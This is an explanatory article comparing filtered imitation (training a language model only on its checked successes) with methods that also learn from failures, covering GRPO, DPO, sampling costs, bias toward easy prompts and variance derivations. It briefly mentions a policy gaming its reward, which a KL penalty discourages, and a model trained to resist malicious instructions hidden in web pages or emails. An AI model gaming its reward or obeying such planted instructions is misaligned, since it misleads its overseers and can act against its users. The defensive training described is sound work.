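# Training language models on their successes only or on their failures too: data efficiency and change in behaviour

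## What are filtered imitation and learning from failures?

Filtered imitation and learning from failures are two ways to improve a language model by having it attempt tasks and checking the attempts. A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it on a very large body of existing writing, then train it to follow instructions and solve problems in a second phase called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, divides it into fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning against automatic checks. In much of this work, a model produces the answers instead of a person, and something else decides which are good.

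Filtered imitation trains the model to reproduce the attempts that pass the check and ignores the failed ones, which are most of the data on a hard task. Learning from failures is a loose name for methods that also use the failed attempts.

### The sampling loop

Both approaches use the same training loop, which *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) explains for newcomers. In each round, the model samples several outputs for a prompt, a scoring rule gives each output a number (the reward), and an update changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

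Suppose the prompt is: "A shop has 7 boxes of 12 eggs and sells 50 eggs. How many eggs are left?" The model being trained is the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over outputs $y$ for each prompt $x$, with parameters $\theta$. It has no single answer to the egg problem. Every possible text has some probability, and sampling draws from that distribution. Four draws might look like this:

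| Output | Working | Answer | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 × 12 = 84, 84 − 50 = 34 | 34 | accepts |
| B | 7 × 12 = 74, 74 − 50 = 24 | 24 | rejects |
| C | 7 × 12 = 84 | 84 | rejects |
| D | 7 × 12 = 84, 84 − 50 = 44 | 44 | rejects |

The *checker* is whatever labels an output as acceptable or not. In this example it is an answer key with one entry. For code it is usually a set of unit tests, and for open-ended writing it may be a person, or a reward model (a second model trained to predict human judgements) with a threshold. An output the checker accepts is a *success*, and one it rejects is a *failure*. The answer key here covers only the last number, so B, C and D count as equally bad, although their mistakes differ.

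The *pass rate* $p$ is the probability that one sampled output for a given prompt is a success. If $p = 0.25$ for the egg problem, four samples contain one success on average, but the probability that they contain at least one is only $1 - 0.75^4 \approx 0.68$. *Pass@k* is the average of this probability over a set of problems, or the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled outputs is a success.

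### Filtered imitation, step by step

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in three steps and calls it RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning). Other authors call it rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or RFT. The steps are listed below, with the repetition written out.

1. Take $M$ prompts and sample $N$ outputs for each from the current policy.
2. Run the checker on all $M \times N$ outputs and put the successes, with their prompts, into a dataset $D$.
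3. Adjust $\theta$ to raise the total log-probability of the kept outputs:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

4. Go back to step 1 with the updated policy, or stop.

The loss, $-J(\theta)$, is the ordinary likelihood loss used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on worked examples. The training code is the same whether the examples come from people or from the model. On the egg problem, only output A enters the dataset $D$, so the update is the same as if outputs B, C and D had never existed.

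The name "rejection sampling" comes from statistics. Lambert explains that when statisticians cannot sample from a complicated distribution, they sample from a simpler one and keep the samples that pass a test. Here, the complicated distribution is good answers, the simpler one is the current model's answers, and the checker applies the test.

Descriptions of the method differ on several choices, such as the number of rounds, and do not always state them. A single round samples all the data from one fixed model, while the iterated version samples new data after each update, so later data reflects what the model has learned since.

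Another choice is how many outputs to keep. With a pass-or-fail checker, the usual rule keeps every success. With a graded reward there is a decision to make, and Lambert works through a small case: five prompts, four outputs each, five outputs to keep. Taking the best output per prompt keeps rewards of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five best overall keeps two outputs for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best reward was only 0.6. So the global rule drifts toward prompts the model already handles, and the per-prompt rule will train on a mediocre answer if that is the best on offer. (Best-of-N sampling, a close relative, picks the best of $N$ outputs when a user asks and does no training at all.)

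Methods also differ in which model each fine-tuning run starts from. RAFT continues from the latest policy. Others discard the updated parameters after each round, keep only the data, and retrain the original model on it. Restarting takes more compute but stops small distortions from accumulating in the parameters.

The outputs can also come from a model other than the policy. Many developers sample outputs from a stronger "teacher" model, filter them, and train a weaker model on those that pass. Data is *on-policy* if the current policy produced it and *off-policy* if an older or different model did.

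### Where the method came from

Xiong and colleagues trace the idea to expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in 2017 for the board game Hex. A tree search found better moves than the neural network could alone, the network learned to imitate them, and the improved network then made the search stronger. Language model training uses the filter in place of the search.

STaR, the "self-taught reasoner" of Zelikman and colleagues (2022), applied the loop to written reasoning. According to Xiong and colleagues, unlike RAFT, it generates one output per prompt by always taking the most likely token, and it retrains from the original model at every iteration. For difficult problems, STaR also put the correct answer into the prompt and asked the model for reasoning that led to it, so one of the earliest methods in the family already made some use of problems the model had failed.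 The line between imitation and reinforcement learning was never sharp. Also in 2022, Uesato and colleagues ran expert iteration on school word problems and called the version that checks only the final answer "final-answer RL".

RAFT and RFT followed in 2023. RAFT selected outputs with reward models, and RFT collected many distinct correct solutions to mathematics problems. ReST-EM, from Singh and colleagues, then described the loop as expectation-maximisation, a classical statistical procedure that alternates between filling in missing data and refitting the model. By then the technique was widely used. Lambert names WebGPT, Anthropic's early assistant and Llama 2 among the systems built with it, and says it still has no standard implementation and no agreed explanation of why it works so well.

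### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning, in the form that matters here, weights each output's contribution to the update by its reward. The basic method, Reinforce, moves $\theta$ along

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

If successes get a reward of 1 and failures get 0, the failures contribute nothing to this expression, so a single step on fresh samples is the same as a step of filtered imitation. Xiong and colleagues give failures a reward of −1, so the same formula raises the probability of successes and lowers that of failures.

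Most methods get the sign another way. They subtract a *baseline*, a reference value, from the reward. What remains is the *advantage*, and its sign determines whether the update pushes an output up or down. A fixed baseline does not alter the average direction of the update over endless fresh samples, but it reduces the scatter from one batch to the next. *GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation), the best-known current method, takes the baseline from the group of outputs sampled for the same prompt:

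$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

The four egg outputs have rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Output A gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the three failures gets about −0.58. If all four had failed, every numerator would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt under GRPO either.

In practice, developers take several update steps on one batch, so the data becomes slightly off-policy after the first step. The standard correction multiplies each token's term by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio so that no token can dominate. Filtered imitation can use the same correction, and Xiong and colleagues call the result RAFT++.

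*DPO* (direct preference optimisation) does without a separate reward during training. It takes pairs of a better output $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, say A and B above, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the one training started from. The loss falls as the gap between the two log-ratios widens.

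*KL divergence* measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it mostly measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting model. If training raises the probability of a correct egg answer from 0.25 to 0.5 without changing the relative odds among the right outputs or among the wrong ones, the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.25) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.75) \approx 0.14$ nats. Many reinforcement learning set-ups subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward. Clay and colleagues explain that this discourages the policy from gaming the reward and losing fluency.

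*Sample efficiency* is improvement per unit of data. The egg problem used one prompt, four sampled outputs and four checker calls, and filtered imitation produced one training example from them. A method can look efficient by one of these counts and inefficient by another, so any claim about sample efficiency needs a stated unit.

With these terms in hand, there are three things to do with a failure:

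- A developer can make it an example to imitate, either by repairing it or by *relabelling*, that is, changing the instruction so that output C correctly answers "How many eggs did the shop start with?".
- A *push-down update*, also called a negative gradient, lowers the probability of the failed output.
- A contrastive method such as DPO sets the failure against a success for the same prompt.

### What developers do in practice

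Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe using filtered imitation and reinforcement learning one after the other. These reports are weak evidence about which is better, since developers publish the stages they kept more often than the ones they tried and dropped. Many of the reported methods follow that of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. Lambert describes four stages in its training: SFT on more than 100,000 heavily filtered reasoning samples; large-scale reinforcement learning; SFT again on about 800,000 samples filtered from the outputs of the reinforcement-learned model; and a last round of reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, finds the same basic sequence in Alibaba's Qwen3 models and describes it as one pipeline run twice.

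Imitation comes first because training that rewards only successes has nothing to reinforce if the model never samples one. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce one exact film quotation, rewarding only outputs that contained it. Qwen2-7B, which started with a pass rate of about 3.5%, made no progress for some 40 steps and then learned the task. Qwen3-1.7B started near 0.5% and never learned it. The task is artificial, and the threshold will differ elsewhere. Partial credit for near misses overcame the problem in their experiments. SFT on good examples also helps, by raising the pass rate beforehand.

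Filtering can also select training data from the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a vision-language model for physical tasks, calls reinforcement learning an expensive way to scale up reasoning, and therefore uses the reinforcement-learned policy to generate data. It samples four candidates per query and keeps those that pass a correctness threshold and further filters, which leaves about a million examples. It then retrains from the clean pre-training checkpoint on these examples and applies a second stage of reinforcement learning to the resulting model. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) reports a similar order for a small reasoning model, with a phase of offline self-distillation between two stages of reinforcement learning.

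Much of the filtered data in 2026 comes from teacher models. *Marathoner* (2026), a project on very long agent tasks, ran Kimi K3 on 53,000 tasks and fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on the 40,820 successful trajectories (a trajectory is the full record of an agent's actions and their results). Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) filtered its data with several checkers. For GPU code, the team rejected programs that did not compile or gave wrong numbers and kept the fastest of the rest, while for chat a reward model picked the best candidate. The team then trained with GRPO, using 16 outputs per prompt. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) filtered visual tool use by keeping trajectories whose answers matched a reference, and the smaller Lightning model received only SFT and reinforcement learning. All this teacher data is off-policy for the model trained on it, so findings about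 models trained on their own successes may not apply.

A correct final result is not always enough for a trajectory to count as a success. The Nemotron 3 Ultra team also dropped software-repair trajectories that showed bad habits along the way, such as cycling endlessly between edits and tests. *GLM-5* (2026) keeps erroneous segments in the trajectory but excludes them from the loss, so the model has the mistake in its context but learns only the recovery.

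*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on a model for personal devices, uses both filtered imitation and learning from failures to make the model resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages or emails. For SFT, the developers discarded every teacher trajectory in which the agent followed such an instruction. During reinforcement learning, they penalised the model whenever it carried one out. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) contrasts successes with failures, sampling answers to visual questions, labelling them by correctness, and training on the accepted and rejected ones using DPO together with a classification loss.

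Some recent recipes depart from this pattern. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open models, three of which went through SFT after reinforcement learning. One phase of that SFT used all trajectories without filtering for correctness. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) makes a larger change, to the last stage. It still trains specialist models with SFT and then GRPO, but it replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage that used to follow with on-policy distillation. The final model samples its own outputs, and more than ten specialists supply target probabilities for each token. This step needs no checker, and wrong answers provide a training signal as well as right ones. GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra also end with a form of on-policy distillation, though Lambert notes that laboratories are far from unanimous about using it.

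## How much of the sampled data does filtering discard?

Unlike on-policy distillation, filtered imitation learns only from successes, so the amount of data it discards depends on the pass rate.

Suppose a developer draws $N$ independent outputs for a prompt with pass rate $p$. The number of successes, $K$, follows a binomial distribution, so

$$\mathbb{E}[K] = Np, \qquad \Pr(K=0) = (1-p)^N$$

Filtering keeps $Np$ outputs on average and discards the other $N(1-p)$. With probability $(1-p)^N$ there is no success at all, and the prompt contributes nothing to that round of training. For a batch of 1,024 prompts with 8 samples each, or 8,192 outputs, the expected numbers are:

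| Pass rate of every prompt | Outputs kept | Outputs discarded | Prompts with no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 819 | 7,373 | 441 |
| 0.01 | 82 | 8,110 | 945 |

At a pass rate of 0.1, the 819 successes come from only 583 prompts. Doubling the samples to 16 per prompt would cut the number of prompts with no successes from 441 to 190, but filtering would still discard 90% of the outputs.

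The share of sampled data that is kept depends heavily on the selection rule. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) sampled 32 outputs for each of 2,048 prompts per round and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, or about 3% of the 65,536 outputs. This share would be the same for a much better or much worse model, because the rule keeps the top-ranked output for every prompt, however good or bad it is. Filtering with a pass-or-fail checker can keep far more if the teacher is strong. The Marathoner project kept about 77% of its teacher's trajectories, assuming the developers ran each task once.

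### The bias towards easy prompts

For any single prompt, filtering leaves the balance among correct answers alone. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, write the distribution of the surviving outputs as

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, v(y,x)}{Z_x}$$

where $\pi$ is the model that produced the samples and $v$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The wrong answers disappear and the right ones keep their relative probabilities. The normalising constant $Z_x$ is the total probability of a success, which is the pass rate.

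The distortion appears when the developer pools the successes from different prompts, because each prompt then supplies data in proportion to its $Z_x$. Suppose half of the 1,024 prompts have a pass rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1. The easy half supplies 3,686 successes and the hard half 410, so 90% of the kept data comes from prompts the model already solved 90% of the time. The number of prompts with no success also depends on how pass rates vary between prompts, not just on their average. Here the average pass rate is 0.5 and the total kept is 4,096, as in the first row of the table, but about 220 prompts have no success instead of 4.

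An obvious fix is to cap the number of successes kept per prompt. A cap of one leaves 512 examples from the easy half and about 292 from the hard half, which raises the hard share from 10% to 36%. The share can't reach 50% because the other 220 hard prompts produced no correct outputs. The hard prompts that remain will also tend to be the easier ones in that half. The cap also discards about 3,300 correct outputs.

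The bias also appears in published datasets. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined the part of MetaMathQA that its developers had built by sampling and filtering answers to competition problems. The hardest of the five difficulty levels had the most problems in the original set but supplied only 10.5% of the kept answers. Sampling had produced no correct answer for 51.1% of the problems in that level. Tong and colleagues note that the bias is weaker on school word problems, where a model can usually find at least one correct answer.

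### Group-based reinforcement learning discards data too

GRPO, as in the egg example, learns nothing from a prompt when every output fails. The same holds when every output succeeds, because all the advantages are again zero. With $N$ outputs, the probability of one or the other is

$$p^N + (1-p)^N$$

With 8 samples per prompt and a pass rate of 0.1, GRPO gets no reward signal from about 441 of 1,024 prompts because all 8 outputs are wrong. Filtered imitation discards the same prompts. At a pass rate of 0.9, GRPO also gets no signal from about 441 prompts, because all 8 outputs are correct. Filtered imitation would train on all 3,528 outputs from those prompts, though the model already produces such answers reliably.

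*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that a group's update is scaled down gradually as its split between successes and failures becomes more uneven. For a group of $N$ samples with $k$ successes, the GRPO update equals the difference between the average gradient directions of the successes and of the failures, multiplied by $\sqrt{k(N-k)}/N$. That factor is 0.5 for four successes in eight, 0.33 for one in eight, and 0 for none or all.

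They then applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using pass rates that other researchers had measured by sampling Llama-3.1-8B 64 times on each. The share of zero-advantage groups falls slowly as groups grow:

| Samples per prompt | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-advantage groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

Drawing groups directly from the recorded outputs gave nearly the same result, 43% at 8 samples. The model solved 11.2% of the problems either 0 or 64 times out of 64. Bay and Yearick call these problems irreducible, which is too strong, because a problem with a true pass rate of 0.01 has a 53% chance of showing no success in 64 attempts. Further sampling would produce successes for some of them.

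These percentages describe a fixed model. During training, the share of all-correct groups rises as the policy learns to solve more prompts reliably. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 35% of prompts produced all-wrong groups in training runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

The same problem arises when the checker scores safety. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a GRPO run on 30 prompts in which the model learned nothing until the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. They explain that a group of eight answers produces no reward-driven gradient if all are unsafe or all are good refusals. This explanation is plausible, but they did not report how many groups were unanimous.

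DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops every group whose responses all get the same reward and samples extra prompts to keep each batch full. If it drops a fraction $f$ of groups, it must sample $1/(1-f)$ times as many prompts on average, or about 1.8 times as many at $f = 0.44$. Dropping the all-wrong groups may also help in itself, since Xiong and colleagues found that training on them can harm the model.

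### What a discarded output costs

In the batch with a pass rate of 0.1, the developer uses 1,024 prompts, 8,192 sampled outputs and 8,192 checker calls to get 819 training examples. If an output averages 2,000 tokens, the model generates about 16 million tokens and trains on about 1.6 million. The count that matters most depends on the task. Prompts are scarce if experts write them, and checking is slow or expensive if people judge the outputs or the tests run for minutes.

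Generating outputs usually takes the most time when training reasoning models with automatic checkers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) divides a training step into generating outputs, scoring them, updating the policy and copying the new parameters to the machines that generate. It cites earlier measurements of 70%, 85% and over 90% for generation's share of the time, and reports new measurements of 49% on ordinary workloads and 58% on longer reasoning. *EfficientRollout* (2026) gives an average of 64% for a 7-billion-parameter model. With outputs of up to 16,000 tokens, *TAILROLL* (2026) reports that generation takes 1,946 of 3,135 seconds per step, or 62%, and *SortedRL* (2026) reports that it uses 70% of compute. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) finds that generation takes at least half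 the training time even for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and that generation time grows roughly in proportion to the number of outputs.

All of these figures come from reinforcement learning, which typically trains on most of what it samples. Filtered imitation skips the update for every failure, so generation should take an even larger share of the time. If the remaining time in the 64% case scaled with the number of outputs trained on, keeping a tenth of the outputs would raise generation's share to about 95%. This is a rough estimate, but it means that time saved on the update matters little when the pass rate is low.

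The number of tokens generated also may not reflect the time taken. In one *EfficientRollout* measurement with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 99% of the outputs finished within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 123 seconds. If the update has to wait for the whole batch, one long answer can delay it after thousands of others have finished.

The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO, DAPO and their own method, Pilot-Commit, which first draws 16 outputs per prompt and then draws 48 more only where the pass rate looks intermediate. They counted the outputs each method needed to reach the best accuracy that GRPO achieved. Dividing those totals by the outputs per step gives the number of steps:

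| Method | Outputs sampled per step | Training steps to target | Outputs sampled to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8,192 | about 190 | 1.56 million |
| DAPO | 24,576 | about 110 | 2.70 million |
| Pilot-Commit | 12,288 | about 85 | 1.04 million |

DAPO needs considerably fewer training steps than GRPO but many more sampled outputs. Pilot-Commit does best on both measures here, but with only 16 samples per prompt in total, its saving over GRPO shrank to between nothing and 1.4 times, depending on the model. Gholipour and colleagues propose comparing methods by the total resources needed to reach a fixed level of quality, but few papers make this possible. Of the 80 methods they compared, only 12 reported improvements in both the resources needed to generate an output and the amount of generation that learning requires.

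### Getting more successes without using the failures

One remedy is to sample hard prompts more often. At a pass rate of $p$, collecting $k$ successes takes $k/p$ samples on average, so 40 successes take about 44 samples at a pass rate of 0.9, 400 at 0.1 and 4,000 at 0.01. Tong and colleagues built one dataset with a target of 40 correct answers per problem, and a second in which the target rose with difficulty, up to 192. They limited the number of attempts so that sampling would stop on problems the model could not solve. Models fine-tuned on these datasets outperformed models fine-tuned on an ordinary filtered dataset of about the same size, 590,000 examples. This is a gain in performance per training example, and generating the data took more samples, though Tong and colleagues point out that developers can reuse the data for many models.

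Another scheme needs fewer samples because it resamples only the prompts that are still unsolved. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an example with 2 samples for every prompt, then 10 more for each unsolved one, then 100 more for each one still unsolved. Under this schedule, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 gets about 2.1 samples on average and yields about 1.9 successes, while one with a pass rate of 0.1 gets about 38 samples and yields about 3.8 successes. The hard prompts would therefore supply two-thirds of the data in the half-easy, half-hard batch. At a pass rate of 0.01, a third of the prompts would still be unsolved after all 112 attempts.

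Zhang and colleagues apply the idea inside GRPO training. Their method, AERO, has a budget of 16 samples per prompt. It first draws 8 for every prompt, then draws two more at a time for prompts with only wrong answers, until one succeeds or the budget runs out. It also discards some failures from groups that contain both successes and failures, and about 4.6 outputs per prompt are used in the update. AERO reduced total training compute by about 48% without a loss of accuracy, but it combines several changes, and the extra sampling accounts for only part of the reduction.

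STaR raises the pass rate by giving the model answer hints. In the egg problem, the developer would tell the model that the answer is 34 and ask for the working, then delete the hint and train on the original question paired with the new working. This can produce usable samples for a prompt whose pass rate is practically zero, where extra sampling is hopeless. However, a model that has seen "34" can write faulty arithmetic and still end with the right number, so the filter will let through more bad reasoning than it does for unaided attempts. The working is also slightly off-policy, because the model wrote it for a different prompt.

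The remaining remedy is to sample from the improved policy, as iterated filtered imitation does. Lin and colleagues chose it over repeated sampling from the starting model because they found it far more sample-efficient. This may be because filtering discards less as the policy improves. By the retention formulas, if one round raises the pass rate on the hard prompts from 0.1 to 0.3, the next 8,192 outputs contain 2,458 successes instead of 819, and the number of lost prompts falls from 441 to 59. But the first round had no training examples from the 441 lost prompts, so any improvement on them has to carry over from the prompts the model did solve.

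## What can a failure teach that a success does not?

At a pass rate of 0.1, filtering discards nine outputs in ten. For a single update on fresh samples, including these failures would not change the average update, but it can make the update less noisy. Failures matter more when those conditions don't hold.

### The average update is the same without failures

Take one prompt, a reward $r$ of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and a constant baseline $b$. The expected update is $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[(r-b)\nabla\log\pi(y)]$, with the prompt left out of the notation. Two lines prove that it does not depend on $b$:

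$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla\sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

$$\mathbb{E}[(r-b)\nabla\log\pi(y)] = \mathbb{E}[r\,\nabla\log\pi(y)] - b\cdot 0$$

Setting $b=0$ gives filtered imitation. With $b=1$, each success has weight 0 and each failure has weight −1, so the model trains only on failures, by making them less likely. Any value in between uses both. All of these choices give the same average parameter update.

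This happens because probabilities sum to one, so raising the total probability of the successes lowers that of the failures by an equal amount. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write such updates as $m_S\,g_S - m_F\,g_F$, where $g_S$ and $g_F$ are the average gradients of $\log\pi$ over successes and over failures. For a constant baseline, the weights are $m_S=(1-b)p$ and $m_F=b(1-p)$. By the first line of the proof, $p\,g_S = -(1-p)\,g_F$. The average failure gradient therefore points in the opposite direction to the average success gradient, and changing $b$ shifts weight between them without changing the expected update.

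The result holds for only one step, and only if the samples come from the current policy and the baseline does not depend on the sampled output, though it can differ between prompts. GRPO's group mean does not quite meet the baseline condition because it includes the output's own reward. This multiplies the average update by $(N-1)/N$ but does not change its direction. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt counts.

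### Failures can reduce noise, mostly on easy prompts

A real batch contains a limited number of samples, so its update can be far from the average. The simplest case has one possible right output, one possible wrong output, and a single parameter, the logit $\theta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-p$ for the success and $-p$ for the failure. One sample therefore contributes $(1-b)(1-p)$ with probability $p$, and $bp$ with probability $1-p$. The mean is $p(1-p)$ for every $b$, but the variance is

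$$p(1-p)(1-p-b)^2$$

At $p=0.1$ the variance is 0.0729 for successes only ($b=0$) and 0.0009 for failures only ($b=1$). With successes only, one draw in ten contributes 0.9 and the rest contribute nothing. With failures only, nine draws in ten contribute 0.1 each and the tenth contributes nothing. Both average 0.09 per draw, but training on successes needs 81 times as many draws for the same precision. At $p=0.9$ the two variances swap.

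The example has only two possible outputs, so ruling out one leaves the other, but a language model can produce many different outputs. On the egg problem, ruling out 24 still leaves 34, 44, 84 and every other number. The example is therefore not a strong argument against filtered imitation, although it makes failures seem most useful on the hard prompts, where filtering discards the most.

Suppose instead that a prompt has thousands of possible outputs, that each is rare, and that all their gradients have about the same length $G$. The variance of a one-sample update, summed over all parameters, is then about $G^2\,[\,p(1-b)^2+(1-p)b^2\,]$. The table compares the two cases, with the last two rows in multiples of $G^2$:

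| Possible outputs | Pass rate | Successes only ($b=0$) | Failures only ($b=1$) | Both ($b=p$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.1 | 0.0729 | 0.0009 | 0.0576 |
| Two | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.0729 | 0.0576 |
| Very many | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Very many | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

When the model produces very many outputs and few pass, filtered imitation is almost as precise as the best constant baseline, while training on failures alone is nine times noisier. Adding failures reduces the noise substantially only on prompts that the model usually solves, where filtering discards few outputs. The number of discarded outputs is therefore a poor measure of how useful they would have been.

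The best baseline is also $1-p$ when there are two outputs, where it removes the variance completely, but $p$ when there are very many. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected reward, which is the pass rate here, as the baseline that minimises variance. This is exact only if the gradients of successes and failures have the same average squared length. That condition is false in the two-output example but more plausible for long texts.

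### Many right answers and one rare mistake

The difference between learning from successes and from failures is easiest to see when a model nearly always succeeds. Suppose a prompt has 99 equally good answers and one bad one, each with its own logit, and the policy gives each answer a probability of 0.01. The probability of failure is then $f=0.01$.

Training on a success raises that answer's logit by 0.99 and lowers every other logit by 0.01, in units of the learning rate. The failure comes up with probability $f=0.01$, so a success comes up with probability $1-f$ and lowers the failure's logit by $f$. An update that pushes down the failure lowers its logit by $1-f$, but the failure comes up with probability only $f$. Both methods therefore lower the failure's logit by $f(1-f)=0.0099$ per draw on average, as the identity requires.

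A typical batch of 100 draws contains 99 successes and one failure. If the batch is used for a single update, the 99 successes together lower the bad answer's logit by 0.99, and the one failure lowers it by the same amount. Training on the failure alone also raises the logits of all 99 good answers equally, by 0.01 each. Training on the successes alone raises the logit of a good answer that came up twice by 1.01, but lowers the logit of one that never came up by 0.99, as much as the bad answer's. About 36 of the 99 good answers will not have come up.

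This bias toward answers that happened to be sampled can build up during training, because an answer that came up in the first batch is more likely to come up in the second. If the policy stayed fixed, the bias would cancel out over infinitely many batches. The build-up is one way that training on successes can cause the loss of diversity researchers measure afterwards.

Training only on failures has the opposite weakness. About 37% of batches of 100 draws would contain no failure and so produce no update. That may be acceptable if the failure is harmless, but if it is rare and serious, a developer would have to look for examples instead of waiting for them.

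### The equality ends when training reuses old data

Once training takes several steps on one dataset, the current policy $\pi$ differs from the policy $\mu$ that produced the data, and the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the data is no longer zero. Changing the baseline now changes the expected update:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[(r-b)\nabla\log\pi(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[r\,\nabla\log\pi(y)] + b\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$$

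Because of the last term, a positive baseline pushes the policy away from the whole dataset, including the good outputs, while a negative baseline pulls the policy back toward it.

The two-output example shows how quickly the methods separate. Suppose a fixed dataset contains 10% successes. Training on them moves the logit by $0.1(1-p)$ per example on average, and training on the failures moves it by $0.9p$:

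| Current pass rate | Step from successes | Step from failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Training steps on successes and failures start out the same size. Steps on successes shrink as the policy comes to match them, while steps on failures grow and keep changing the policy after the failure has almost disappeared.

Studies of off-policy training report the same change in the baseline's role. In experiments with stored data, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) found that the baseline mainly sets the balance between positive and negative examples, and that the right balance was essential to good performance. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) analyses a method that lowers the baseline below the group's average reward. Lowering it weakens the push against failures and is equivalent to adding supervised fine-tuning towards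 the policy that produced the data.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a case where raising the baseline helped. The researchers drew samples from a separate distribution instead of from the policy, and got poor results when they used those samples' average reward as the baseline. They showed algebraically that raising the baseline was equivalent to adding gradient ascent on the loss, which lowers the samples' probability, so they used that update directly. Without clipping, the usual ratio correction, $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$, would in principle restore the equality, but the ratios become very noisy once the policy $\pi$ and the sampling distribution $\mu$ are far apart.

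### Why imitating stored successes still works

Plain filtered imitation has no such correction, yet it still works when trained for many steps on the same data. Qin and Springenberg (2025) explain why in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. Building on earlier results in reinforcement learning, they show that filtered imitation maximises a lower bound on the expected reward.

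Let $\pi_0$ be the model that produced the data and $p_0$ its pass rate on a prompt. The expected reward of the new policy, which is its pass rate, can be rewritten as an average over the old samples:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\,r(y)\right]$$

Next, they apply the inequality $u \ge 1+\ln u$ to the ratio. Failures drop out because their reward is zero. Writing $D^+$ for the successes and keeping the constant terms gives

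$$J(\theta)\ \ge\ p_0\left(1+\mathbb{E}_{y\in D^+}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]\right)$$

Only $\ln\pi_\theta(y)$ depends on the parameters, and filtered imitation maximises its average over the successes. Each step that raises this average also raises a lower bound on the pass rate. Training that repeatedly lowers the probability of stored failures has no comparable guarantee.

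At the start, the true pass rate and the bound both equal $p_0$. The bound then loosens as the policy moves away from the model that produced the data, as Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*. If $p_0=0.1$ and the policy learns to reproduce the successes perfectly, its true pass rate is 1 but the bound is only $0.1(1+\ln 10)\approx 0.33$. This is harmless here, because maximising the bound still leads to the best policy.

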